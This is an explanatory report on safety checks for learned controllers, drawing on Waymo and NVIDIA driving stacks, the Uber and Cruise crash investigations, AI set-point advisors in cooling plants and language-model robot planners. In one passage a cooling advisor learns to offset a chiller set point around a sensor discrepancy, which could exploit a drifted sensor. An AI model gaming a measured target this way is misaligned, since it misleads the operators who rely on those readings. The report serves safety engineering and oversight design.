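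NVIDIA's classical stack has its own perception software, which makes shared software errors less likely, but the diagram shows both stacks receiving the same sensor data. Robohorizon reports that the demonstration car had no lidar and ran everything on one chip. If so, low sun could blind both stacks at once, and a fault in the chip could stop both. In a level 2 car, the only independent means of seeing the road would then be the driver.

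Separate sensing helps most with solid objects. Lidar pulses bounce off a truck whether or not any network recognizes it, so a checker with direct access to lidar data could refuse any path through something solid. Radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust, so it could correct the stopped truck's reported speed. The drawback is false alarms, since steam or a drifting plastic bag may look solid enough to brake for.

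Using several kinds of sensor helps much less with reading signs and signals than with detecting objects. Waymo relies on cameras to read signs and detect the colour of traffic lights, which lidar and radar cannot do. A car with three kinds of sensor may therefore have three ways to detect a truck but only one way to detect a red light. Maps can supply a permanent speed limit or the position of a junction, but not a lane closure that began an hour ago.

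### The end-to-end dispute

Waymo published its August 2026 account partly to argue against rivals. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that "pure end-to-end systems" did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. He argues that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car cannot retry after a mistake. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies going further towards networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

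The two sides have more in common than this suggests. Waymo also trains its model end to end, and has given up most of its early specialized modules, which it now calls "modular spaghetti". It wants the data, not "brittle human priors", to decide what is relevant. The best argument for end-to-end driving is also that the data should decide this. A list of objects might record a pedestrian's position and speed but leave out that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. A network that works from the images can use that detail even if no engineer thought to include it.

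A network trained end to end can still have its output checked. In Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described Alpamayo as trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out", yet NVIDIA pairs it with a separate safety stack. Axios does not report which safety checks Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use, so its description of their networks does not show that they lack such checks. Waymo's objection applies to a design in which the network controls the steering without any check, and it is unclear how many companies intend to build one.

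A better reason to doubt outer checks is that they also make mistakes, which matter more as the learned driver improves. Suppose the driver proposes one unsafe trajectory in a million, and the checker catches 99% of unsafe trajectories but wrongly refuses one safe trajectory in 100,000. The checker will then refuse about ten safe trajectories for each unsafe one it catches. If the driver becomes ten times safer, that rises to about 100. Each needless refusal may cause sudden braking in traffic, and a fallback can injure people, as happened when a Cruise robotaxi tried to pull over after a crash.

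The calculation is a reason to prefer a narrow checker that enforces a few physical rules with very few false alarms. A broad, learned checker, which also judges traffic law and context, can catch more kinds of error but can also be wrong in more ways. The calculation is not a reason to remove the checker, because a needless slowdown usually does far less harm than a collision the checker fails to prevent.

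Waymo also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios observes that the standards Waymo wants the industry and regulators to adopt would favour a company with its long head start, and concludes that Waymo's experience gives its argument weight but does not settle the debate.

### Crash rates and recalls

The best independent comparison with human drivers supports Waymo's claim to be safer. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an institute funded by US insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The cars had 64 police-reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Chance alone cannot explain the gap, since the statistical uncertainty in a count of 64 crashes is about a quarter in either direction. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human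 drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Fatal crashes are too rare for this sample to measure their rate. US drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death in 50 million miles. The institute also warns that current crash-reporting rules cannot support monitoring driverless cars at scale.

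Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. One would expect this pattern from a car that obeys a following-distance rule, but also from a well-trained driver that never gets distracted and has no checker. The crash rate depends on the whole system, including the sensors, the maps, the remote staff and Waymo's choice of where and when to drive. The data also end in 2024, before Waymo published its descriptions of the current design. To isolate the validation layer's contribution, Waymo would have to record the trajectories that the layer rejected and simulate what would have happened without the layer, but it has not published such a study.

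Tesla's figures are even less informative about architecture. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the two months after the driverless Cybercab service launched, but a crash rate cannot be calculated without the mileage. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further fatal crashes in federal records, but redactions limit what the public can learn from them. *Tesla FSD and Robotaxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. But the share of driving off highways, which is harder, rose from 36% to 42% over roughly the same period. Most of these miles also had a human supervisor, who may have prevented some crashes and caused others. Even perfect data would not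 settle the dispute, because Tesla and Waymo differ in their sensors, their maps and how they check the network.

Recalls are more revealing because they describe particular trajectories that the validation layer did not stop. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, states that the car detected potentially untraversable water and drove on at reduced speed. A simple rule against entering such water would have helped, but better sensors would not, because the car had already detected the water.

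NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update.

Freeway construction has been the most persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and seven on one day in May when cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. It attributes these to the cars wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. Since the fault could lie in judgement, perception or both, an outsider cannot tell whether separate sensing would have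 helped. Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways on 25 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes. The company released another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three days later three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or injury, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The RSS following rule can be proved, but it would not have kept these cars out, because a car can satisfy it in an empty lane behind a row of cones, where there may be no car ahead to keep a distance from.

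California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles and has no final remedy yet. Waymo has narrowed the operational domain while it works on the software, as it did after the flood.

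## The Uber and Cruise crashes: safety functions that were disabled or misinformed

Waymo and NVIDIA publish little about how their safety checks and fallbacks behave when something goes wrong, but investigators have reconstructed the Uber and Cruise crashes down to fractions of a second. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck a pedestrian while its factory emergency braking was switched off. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along the road because its fallback, which ran as designed, was given a wrong description of the crash. Neither company had proved its safety functions correct, but a proof would not have stopped them from being switched off or given wrong information.

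### Tempe, March 2018

Uber was testing self-driving software in a modified Volvo XC90, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across the road ahead of the car, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, sets out how the software interpreted her:

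| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Switches between the two above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
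| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognizes an emergency and waits |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown |

The sensors detected her early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore never identified that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

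Uber built in the wait at 1.2 seconds because the software raised false alarms. The wait applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software held off for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator during that time. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

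The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the wait began, moving at 19.3 m/s:

- distance to stop at 7 m/s²: 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26.6 m
- speed after 22 m of such braking: √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s, or 18 mph

The car could not have stopped within Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², but braking at that limit immediately would have more than halved the impact speed. The wait used up about 19 of the 22 m. Uber also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². With that limit, the car would have hit her at 30 mph or more even without the wait.

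### Why Uber switched off the Volvo's braking

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both were active when a person drove but were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and that the brake module had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them.

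In a Simplex design, the decision module would resolve the conflict between Uber's software and the car's factory braking system. It could simply apply the harder braking command, but the car would then brake for false alarms from either system. Uber avoided the conflict by disabling the factory system, and its own software did not brake as hard or as readily.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results may be optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about the 43 mph limit of the pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle,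 and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

All five conditions of the safety argument failed in some way: the model left out jaywalkers, the software misread what it sensed, emergency action came late, Uber had bypassed the factory check, and the fallback, a human operator, did not work. The last failure was decisive because Uber relied on the operator to cover for the others. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. Uber had made the task harder by reducing the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash.

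Uber already had the means to discover these weaknesses. Its operators routinely met people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained these operators on a closed course with motorized dummies. Sending a dummy across the path of a car driven by the software could have revealed the tracking fault. Cameras also filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

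When Uber resumed public testing in December 2018, the Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed priority rules with Volvo, so the conflict took at most nine months to solve. It had also:

- removed the one-second wait and allowed braking to soften an impact
- raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³
- kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed
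- allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block
- put a second person back in the car and added a camera that detected inattention.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45. The change might still have had side effects at the old speed.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) released an investigation that it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The safety engineer Philip Koopman combined their timelines (Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*):

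| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
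| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| About 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet from its first stop |

Exponent argues that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact, but Koopman objects that the car could have, by braking the moment the pedestrian entered its lane. Exponent calculated that braking any later would not have prevented contact, so the car would have had to react instantly or anticipate danger when the Nissan hit her. Dragging her was a clearer failure, because the car had already stopped.

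According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its software chose how to respond to a collision based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Sometimes the car would stay put, but in many cases it would pull over out of traffic. The software located the impact using the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before. The pedestrian was lying too close to the car for its lidar to see most of her. Only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was visible, so the software calculated that she was beside the car and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

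A second error then set the car moving. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over is supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for another place to stop. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and the parts worked as Cruise had designed them to with the information they received.

### A fallback that depends on the description

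After a minor side collision with another car, pulling over is sensible because it clears the lane and makes it less likely that someone will run into the stopped car. If a person is trapped underneath, any movement can injure them, so the car should stay still even if it blocks traffic. The state "stopped in a traffic lane with someone underneath" is therefore outside the safe set of the pull-over maneuver, even though pulling over from the same place is safe when nobody is there.

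Staying put can be the better choice even if someone is probably not under the car. Suppose dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane while someone checks. Pulling over is then justified only if the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 1,000. Cruise's car had just braked for, hit and driven over an object that it presumed might be a person, so the chance was far higher than that.

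The Cruise car responded wrongly to the crash because its sensing was wrong. This was also a common-cause failure, since the software used the same object tracking to drive the car and to choose its response to the crash. The wheel-speed monitor that finally stopped the car used different information. It detected only that the car was not moving normally, not that a person was there, but without it the car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet.

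Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise estimated that its collision software could contribute to a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the expected number of such crashes was between 0.05 and 0.5. Engineers could have tested for the problem directly by running a car into a dummy lying on the road. They could also have fed the software a wrong impact location in simulation and checked whether any response it chose could hurt someone.

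Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and wrote an update that would have kept the car in the crash stationary. By then California had suspended Cruise's permit, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation, notes that Cruise had ceased operations, so the update was never in use on the road for long.

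### Waiting for a human

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving after a collision. Cruise's staff connected about three seconds after the car began to pull over, so even a short wait would have given them a chance to keep it still. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly because the public had criticized robotaxis for getting stranded in traffic. Stopping can also cause crashes, and in a separate recall (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* 24E-067), Cruise acknowledged that its cars' unexpected braking could lead to rear-end collisions.

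Waiting for remote confirmation caused problems on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood waiting in already congested streets. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and told the cars to pull over and park.

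Delays can grow quickly once requests exceed capacity. Suppose 20 people each handle one request a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait seven and a half minutes. Stationary cars can also block others that no longer need help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have to free them in a particular order.

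Waymo told a state regulator that its stopped cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency personnel once spent 53 minutes on hold.

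The timing condition failed because the human check did not finish while its answer was still useful. The fallback also failed in a way that testing a single car would not reveal, because one car waiting at a junction is only a nuisance, while a power cut can make many cars wait at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is only partly convincing, since the software determined how often the cars asked for help, and Waymo's first remedy was to change the software.

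Waymo says its confirmation policy dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, but those outages were weak evidence of how it would work with a larger fleet in a larger blackout. Simulating a citywide power cut with the current number of cars and staff would have been a better test. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively, and has promised to improve its emergency procedures. However, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, the company could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges or commit to building the city's "avoid the area" alerts into its software.

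A car that has hit a person should stay still until a human approves further movement, as Cruise's car should have done. This requirement would have added almost nothing to the staff's workload, because NHTSA's review of 2,759 reports from Cruise found only five collisions with pedestrians. Waymo's cars waited for humans too often at dark traffic signals, which can produce thousands of decisions in a day, so a car needs a safe way to handle them when nobody answers. Both problems can be solved together because collisions with pedestrians are so much rarer than decisions at dark signals.

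## Cooling and process plants: learned advice given as set points

A cooling plant changes slowly, so it has more time to respond than a driverless car, which must find another safe action within a second or so of rejecting a trajectory. The plant can also go back to the automatic controls that ran it before anyone added a learned advisor. Alternatively, those controls can keep running while the advisor adjusts their set points, or target values. Engineers have used this arrangement in commercial buildings, drawing on work in Google's data centers.

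### From recommendations to direct control

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended ways to cool data centers more efficiently. Human operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out. They learned some useful habits from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that it took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the version that replaced it, which acts without waiting for an operator. Every five minutes:

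1. The advisor, which runs in the cloud, receives readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. It discards actions that it has low confidence in or that break the operators' constraints, and picks those that should use the least energy.
4. The data center's local control system checks the chosen actions against its own constraints, then carries them out.

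Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards: the confidence estimate, the double check of constraints, monitoring for violations, a switch to a neutral state after a violation, a smooth transition during that switch, constant communication between the cloud and the plant, conventional rules that can take over, and a human override. The advisor produces the confidence estimate, so the estimate can be wrong when the advisor is wrong. The local check, the conventional rules and the override do not have this weakness, though Google has not published a proof or certificate for the local system.

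Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12% to around 30%, compared with performance before AI control. Google gave up some savings for safety by restricting the system to a narrow operating range. The 30% is a twelve-month average, which should even out seasonal differences, but other changes at the data centers may have contributed to the improvement.

### Two commercial buildings

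*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a fairer comparison. The team worked with the building-controls supplier Trane Technologies at a university and at a complex of shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The advisor and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days for about three months. The team compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the two hours after each handover. The advisor used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex, even though engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the test.

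The advisor chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of chillers (large refrigeration machines that cool the water). The building management system checked these settings and could change them before passing them on. Each chiller's own controller then worked to reach its target temperature.

The advisor had to respect 59 limits on the settings and 24 on later measurements, such as the temperature of the water supply. It could guarantee the limits on settings by never proposing anything outside them. For the measurements, it relied on predictions from ten neural networks and rejected a proposal if the average prediction plus one standard deviation crossed the limit. For example, if the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.7°F, the proposal passes with a standard deviation of 0.2°F but not with one of 0.4°F.

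This second check is learned, and an early version of its networks had a serious fault. They were trained on records of the rule-based controller, which rarely varied many of its settings. The networks could therefore predict well from the weather and demand alone. Their predictions often did not depend on the proposed settings, and in those cases every proposal got the same verdict. The average prediction error did not reveal the fault. The team found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. They then chose the networks' inputs more carefully and trained them only on data from the advisor's own decisions, which were more varied.

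In service, the advisor and the rule-based controller both sometimes broke the measurement limits, at about the same rate. That rate is acceptable for comfort in a shopping center but would not be for the pressure in a chemical reactor.

There is little public evidence of wider use. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) mentions a system for the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and a 15,000 m² building in Northern Europe where learned agents took control in 2020. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from Luo and colleagues as two live experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-center system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system may be a form of predictive control, though Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm similar to the data-center one.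 Whether the system counts as reinforcement learning matters little for safety, since the local system checks the proposed actions either way.

### Five checks on a message

A controller should check five things before it acts on a new set point. The permitted ranges below come from one of the two buildings.

First, the advisor's message has to state the unit of each set point. Luo and colleagues found sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. Suppose an advisor recommends a pump flow of 3,000 liters per minute, which is about 790 US gallons, and the controller treats the number as gallons. The pump will deliver almost four times the recommended flow, and a check against the permitted range of 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute will not catch the mistake, because 3,000 is within that range.

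The range itself was 40 to 52°F for chilled water. It is easy to check, but the check helps only if the sensors are accurate. At one point, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The advisor learned to recommend a chiller set point of 47°F so that the main sensor would read exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful discovery, and it is if the main sensor is accurate. If that sensor has drifted 2°F too low, the water is really at 47°F and the advisor has learned to exploit the error. A controller that compared the two sensors could at least raise an alarm.

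The third check limits how far a setting may move at once. The buildings' advisor changed its settings in fixed steps, up to a maximum. If the chilled water setting could move at most 1°F per message, and messages came every five minutes, going from 42 to 52°F would take 50 minutes, which would give operators time to notice a bad trend.

The controller also needs the age of the data behind the advice. The buildings' advisor had about a minute to compute its advice, and could fill a gap in the data with an earlier reading. If that reading can be 15 minutes old when the computation starts, it can be about 16 minutes old when the message is sent. The message should therefore include the time of its oldest important measurement as well as the time of sending.

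Finally, the controller needs a rule for what to do when advice stops. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, assume that the controller keeps the last value if the model fails or times out. This works for a short gap, but a setting chosen on a cool morning may not provide enough cooling by the afternoon. In the two buildings, the rule-based controller took over if the advisor found no permitted action or broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. A sensible rule would hold the last value for a cycle or two and then hand over to the rule-based controller. The controller needs its own timer for this, because a crashed advisor cannot report its own failure.

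### Safe settings in an unsafe order

A message can pass all five checks and still cause trouble because of what came before it or what comes next. To reduce wear, Luo and colleagues did not let chillers switch on or off more than once every two hours. Suppose each chiller can handle 300 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW), and at 10:00 the building needs 280 tons, rising by 40 tons an hour. Turning off the second chiller is safe at that moment and saves energy. After 10:30 one chiller is no longer enough, but the second cannot restart until noon, when the building will be 60 tons short. The advisor's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team used fixed rules for this decision.

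Frequent changes of setting can also make a plant unstable, even when every setting is stable on its own. Suppose engineers have a function *V* for each setting that combines errors in temperature, flow and so on into one measure of how far the plant is from its desired state. While the setting stays the same, its *V* shrinks towards zero. But an error that is small under one setting's *V* may be large under another's. If the setting changes too often, the errors may grow faster than they die away.

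A standard result in control theory says how long to wait. The plant remains stable if

τ > ln(μ)/λ

where τ is the average time between changes (the average dwell time), μ is the largest factor by which *V* can grow when the setting changes, λ is the rate at which *V* shrinks under a fixed setting, and ln is the natural logarithm. The reasoning is short. A change multiplies *V* by at most μ, and the wait that follows multiplies it by at most e^(−λτ). The product of the two is below 1 exactly when the condition holds.

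As an illustration, take μ = 4 and λ = 0.1 per minute. The condition requires an average of ln(4)/0.1 ≈ 13.9 minutes between changes:

| Time between changes | Upper limit on *V* after one change and wait | Upper limit after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.4 times the starting value | About 42,000 times |
| 10 minutes | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 15 minutes | 0.89 times | 0.63 times |
| 30 minutes | 0.20 times | 0.04 times |

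An advisor that changed the settings every five minutes would therefore fall outside the guarantee. The plant might still be stable, because the figures are upper limits rather than predictions, but nobody would have proved it. The advisor can still send messages every five minutes if most repeat the current setting. A checker could enforce this with a counter that allows a change only on every third message.

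Because the condition concerns an average, it allows three changes in quick succession if a long pause follows, and those three changes could multiply *V* by as much as 64. A plant with a hard temperature limit therefore also needs a cap on such bursts. This form of the condition also assumes that all the settings share the same desired state, as when an advisor only adjusts how strongly a controller reacts. Each new set point moves the desired state and adds error, so engineers can at best prove that the plant stays within some distance of its moving target.

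### Keeping the shutdown system separate

Refineries and chemical plants usually have another layer of protection. The ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures near their targets, while a separate shutdown system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, stops the process if a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Suppose a reactor normally runs at 150°C and the shutdown system cuts off its feed at 180°C. An advisor might be allowed to move the target between 140 and 160°C, but it would have no connection to the shutdown system and so could not change the 180°C limit. If the ordinary temperature sensor failed and gave the advisor, the checker and the controller the same wrong reading, the shutdown system could still stop the reaction.

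An advisor can weaken this protection without changing the shutdown system, by making it act more often. As with an aircraft's fallback, each use is another chance to fail. If the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 uses and is needed once in 10 years, the plant will have an accident about every 10,000 years. An advisor that runs the reactor closer to its limit and triggers the system every month would shorten that to about 83 years.

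ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, takes account of this effect. It appears in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition. It sorts AI by its relation to the safety function, which here is the shutdown system:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically |
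| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions (for example, diagnostics) |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, and extra methods can fill the gaps for Class II. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are likely to be Class II or III. A Class III model is therefore acceptable only at level D, where existing standards apply whatever the technology.

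A set-point advisor that can push a process towards its shutdown limit belongs at level C, even if it is not connected to the shutdown system. To bring it to level D, engineers would have to keep its permitted range so far from the limit that bad advice could not trigger a shutdown. The classification allows AI to keep learning during operation only at level D. The advisor in the two commercial buildings retrained every day, so a similar one in a chemical plant would need either a range restricted in this way or fixed weights.

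The report also warns that simple limits on an AI's output are usually unsuitable for systems that respond slowly. A reactor's safety depends on its current temperature and how fast that is rising, as well as on the latest set point. For such systems, the report suggests barrier functions like those used in the F-16 flight tests.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance rather than requirements. According to Nemko, a certification company, it is groundwork for a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, states that Part 1 of the specification will contain requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. Industry,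 like aviation, is therefore writing its detailed rules after the first systems have gone into service.

### Language models as plant advisors

A language model that takes several seconds to answer is too slow to steer a car, but fast enough to advise a plant every five minutes. Du and Chan conclude that the best trade-off between guarantees and capability is to let the model adjust a controller's parameters while a certified controller keeps running. They cite systems that tune the controllers of cars, boats and truck convoys. Models that issue commands directly can handle more kinds of tasks but have the weakest guarantees.

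Du and Chan argue that a wrong parameter can do only limited harm. If the parameter is wrong by at most ε, and the controller's output changes by at most *L* for each unit of the parameter, the output is wrong by at most *L*ε. A controller that can tolerate disturbances of that size will stay near its target. They call this a design template, not a theorem, because the assumptions about the controller, the model's errors and when to consult the model differ between systems. Nobody has a reliable value for ε, since a language model can be confident and badly wrong.

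The range check at the interface puts a rough limit on the error in the set point. If it accepts only 40 to 52°F, and the ideal set point lies in that range, the accepted set point cannot be wrong by more than 12°F. If the controller opens a valve by 3 percentage points per degree, its output will be wrong by at most 36 points. Narrowing the range to 44 to 46°F cuts this to 6 points but reduces how much energy the advice can save.

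A guarantee for each fixed setting does not cover frequent changes between settings. Du and Chan's statement that the controller also keeps its guarantees when a model adjusts the controller's parameters is therefore too broad. They acknowledge that researchers have hardly analyzed stability when a language model triggers the changes. Until that analysis exists, designers will have to work out a safe dwell time between changes for each plant.

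*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in the US and six other countries, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in computer systems that control physical equipment, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The voluntary guidance also advises operators to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

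This does not seem to rule out a language model that suggests set points within limits that engineers have chosen. The model should not choose the permitted range, the minimum time between changes or the shutdown limit, because these are the safety decisions. Requiring a human to approve every message would be less useful. At one message every five minutes, an operator would have to approve 288 a day, and Google's operators had already found this kind of work too demanding. CISA also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run a plant manually, which is a reason to make conventional automation the first fallback.

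An advisor in the cloud also raises a security problem. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the plant without giving outside systems a permanent way in, but a set-point advisor has to send set points back. A message containing 12 numbers exposes far less than a remote login. However, an attacker who takes over the advisor could still send the worst sequence of set points that the checks allow, so engineers should test that sequence as well as the advisor's normal behavior.

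## Robots that take plans from language models

A language model that advises a robot sends a plan made of words or short commands. Whether the plan is safe can depend on what the objects are, who is nearby and what the person giving the instruction meant. This makes the model harder to confine than an advisor that sends a cooling plant a dozen numbers, where engineers can fix a permitted range for each number. Designers therefore tend to use one checker to test the plan against rules before the robot starts and another to test each movement as the robot carries out the plan.

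### One instruction, three layers

Suppose someone tells an office robot to take the knife in the kitchen to Ana. The language model turns the instruction into steps that the robot's software can run:

1. goto(kitchen)
2. pick_up(knife)
3. goto(office)
4. hand_over(knife, Ana)

A plan checker compares the steps in the language model's plan with safety rules. If the steps pass, other software turns each one into movements, and a safety filter adjusts any movement that would bring the arm too close to an obstacle. Many of these filters use barrier functions, as the F-16 work did.

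| Layer | What it works with | A danger it can catch | A danger it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The instruction and a description of the scene | Ana is four years old | Anything it misreads or invents |
| Plan checker | Names of actions, objects and places | The route enters a forbidden room | Someone steps in front of the robot |
| Motion filter | Shapes, positions and speeds | The arm is about to hit Ana | The object is a knife, and the blade points at her |

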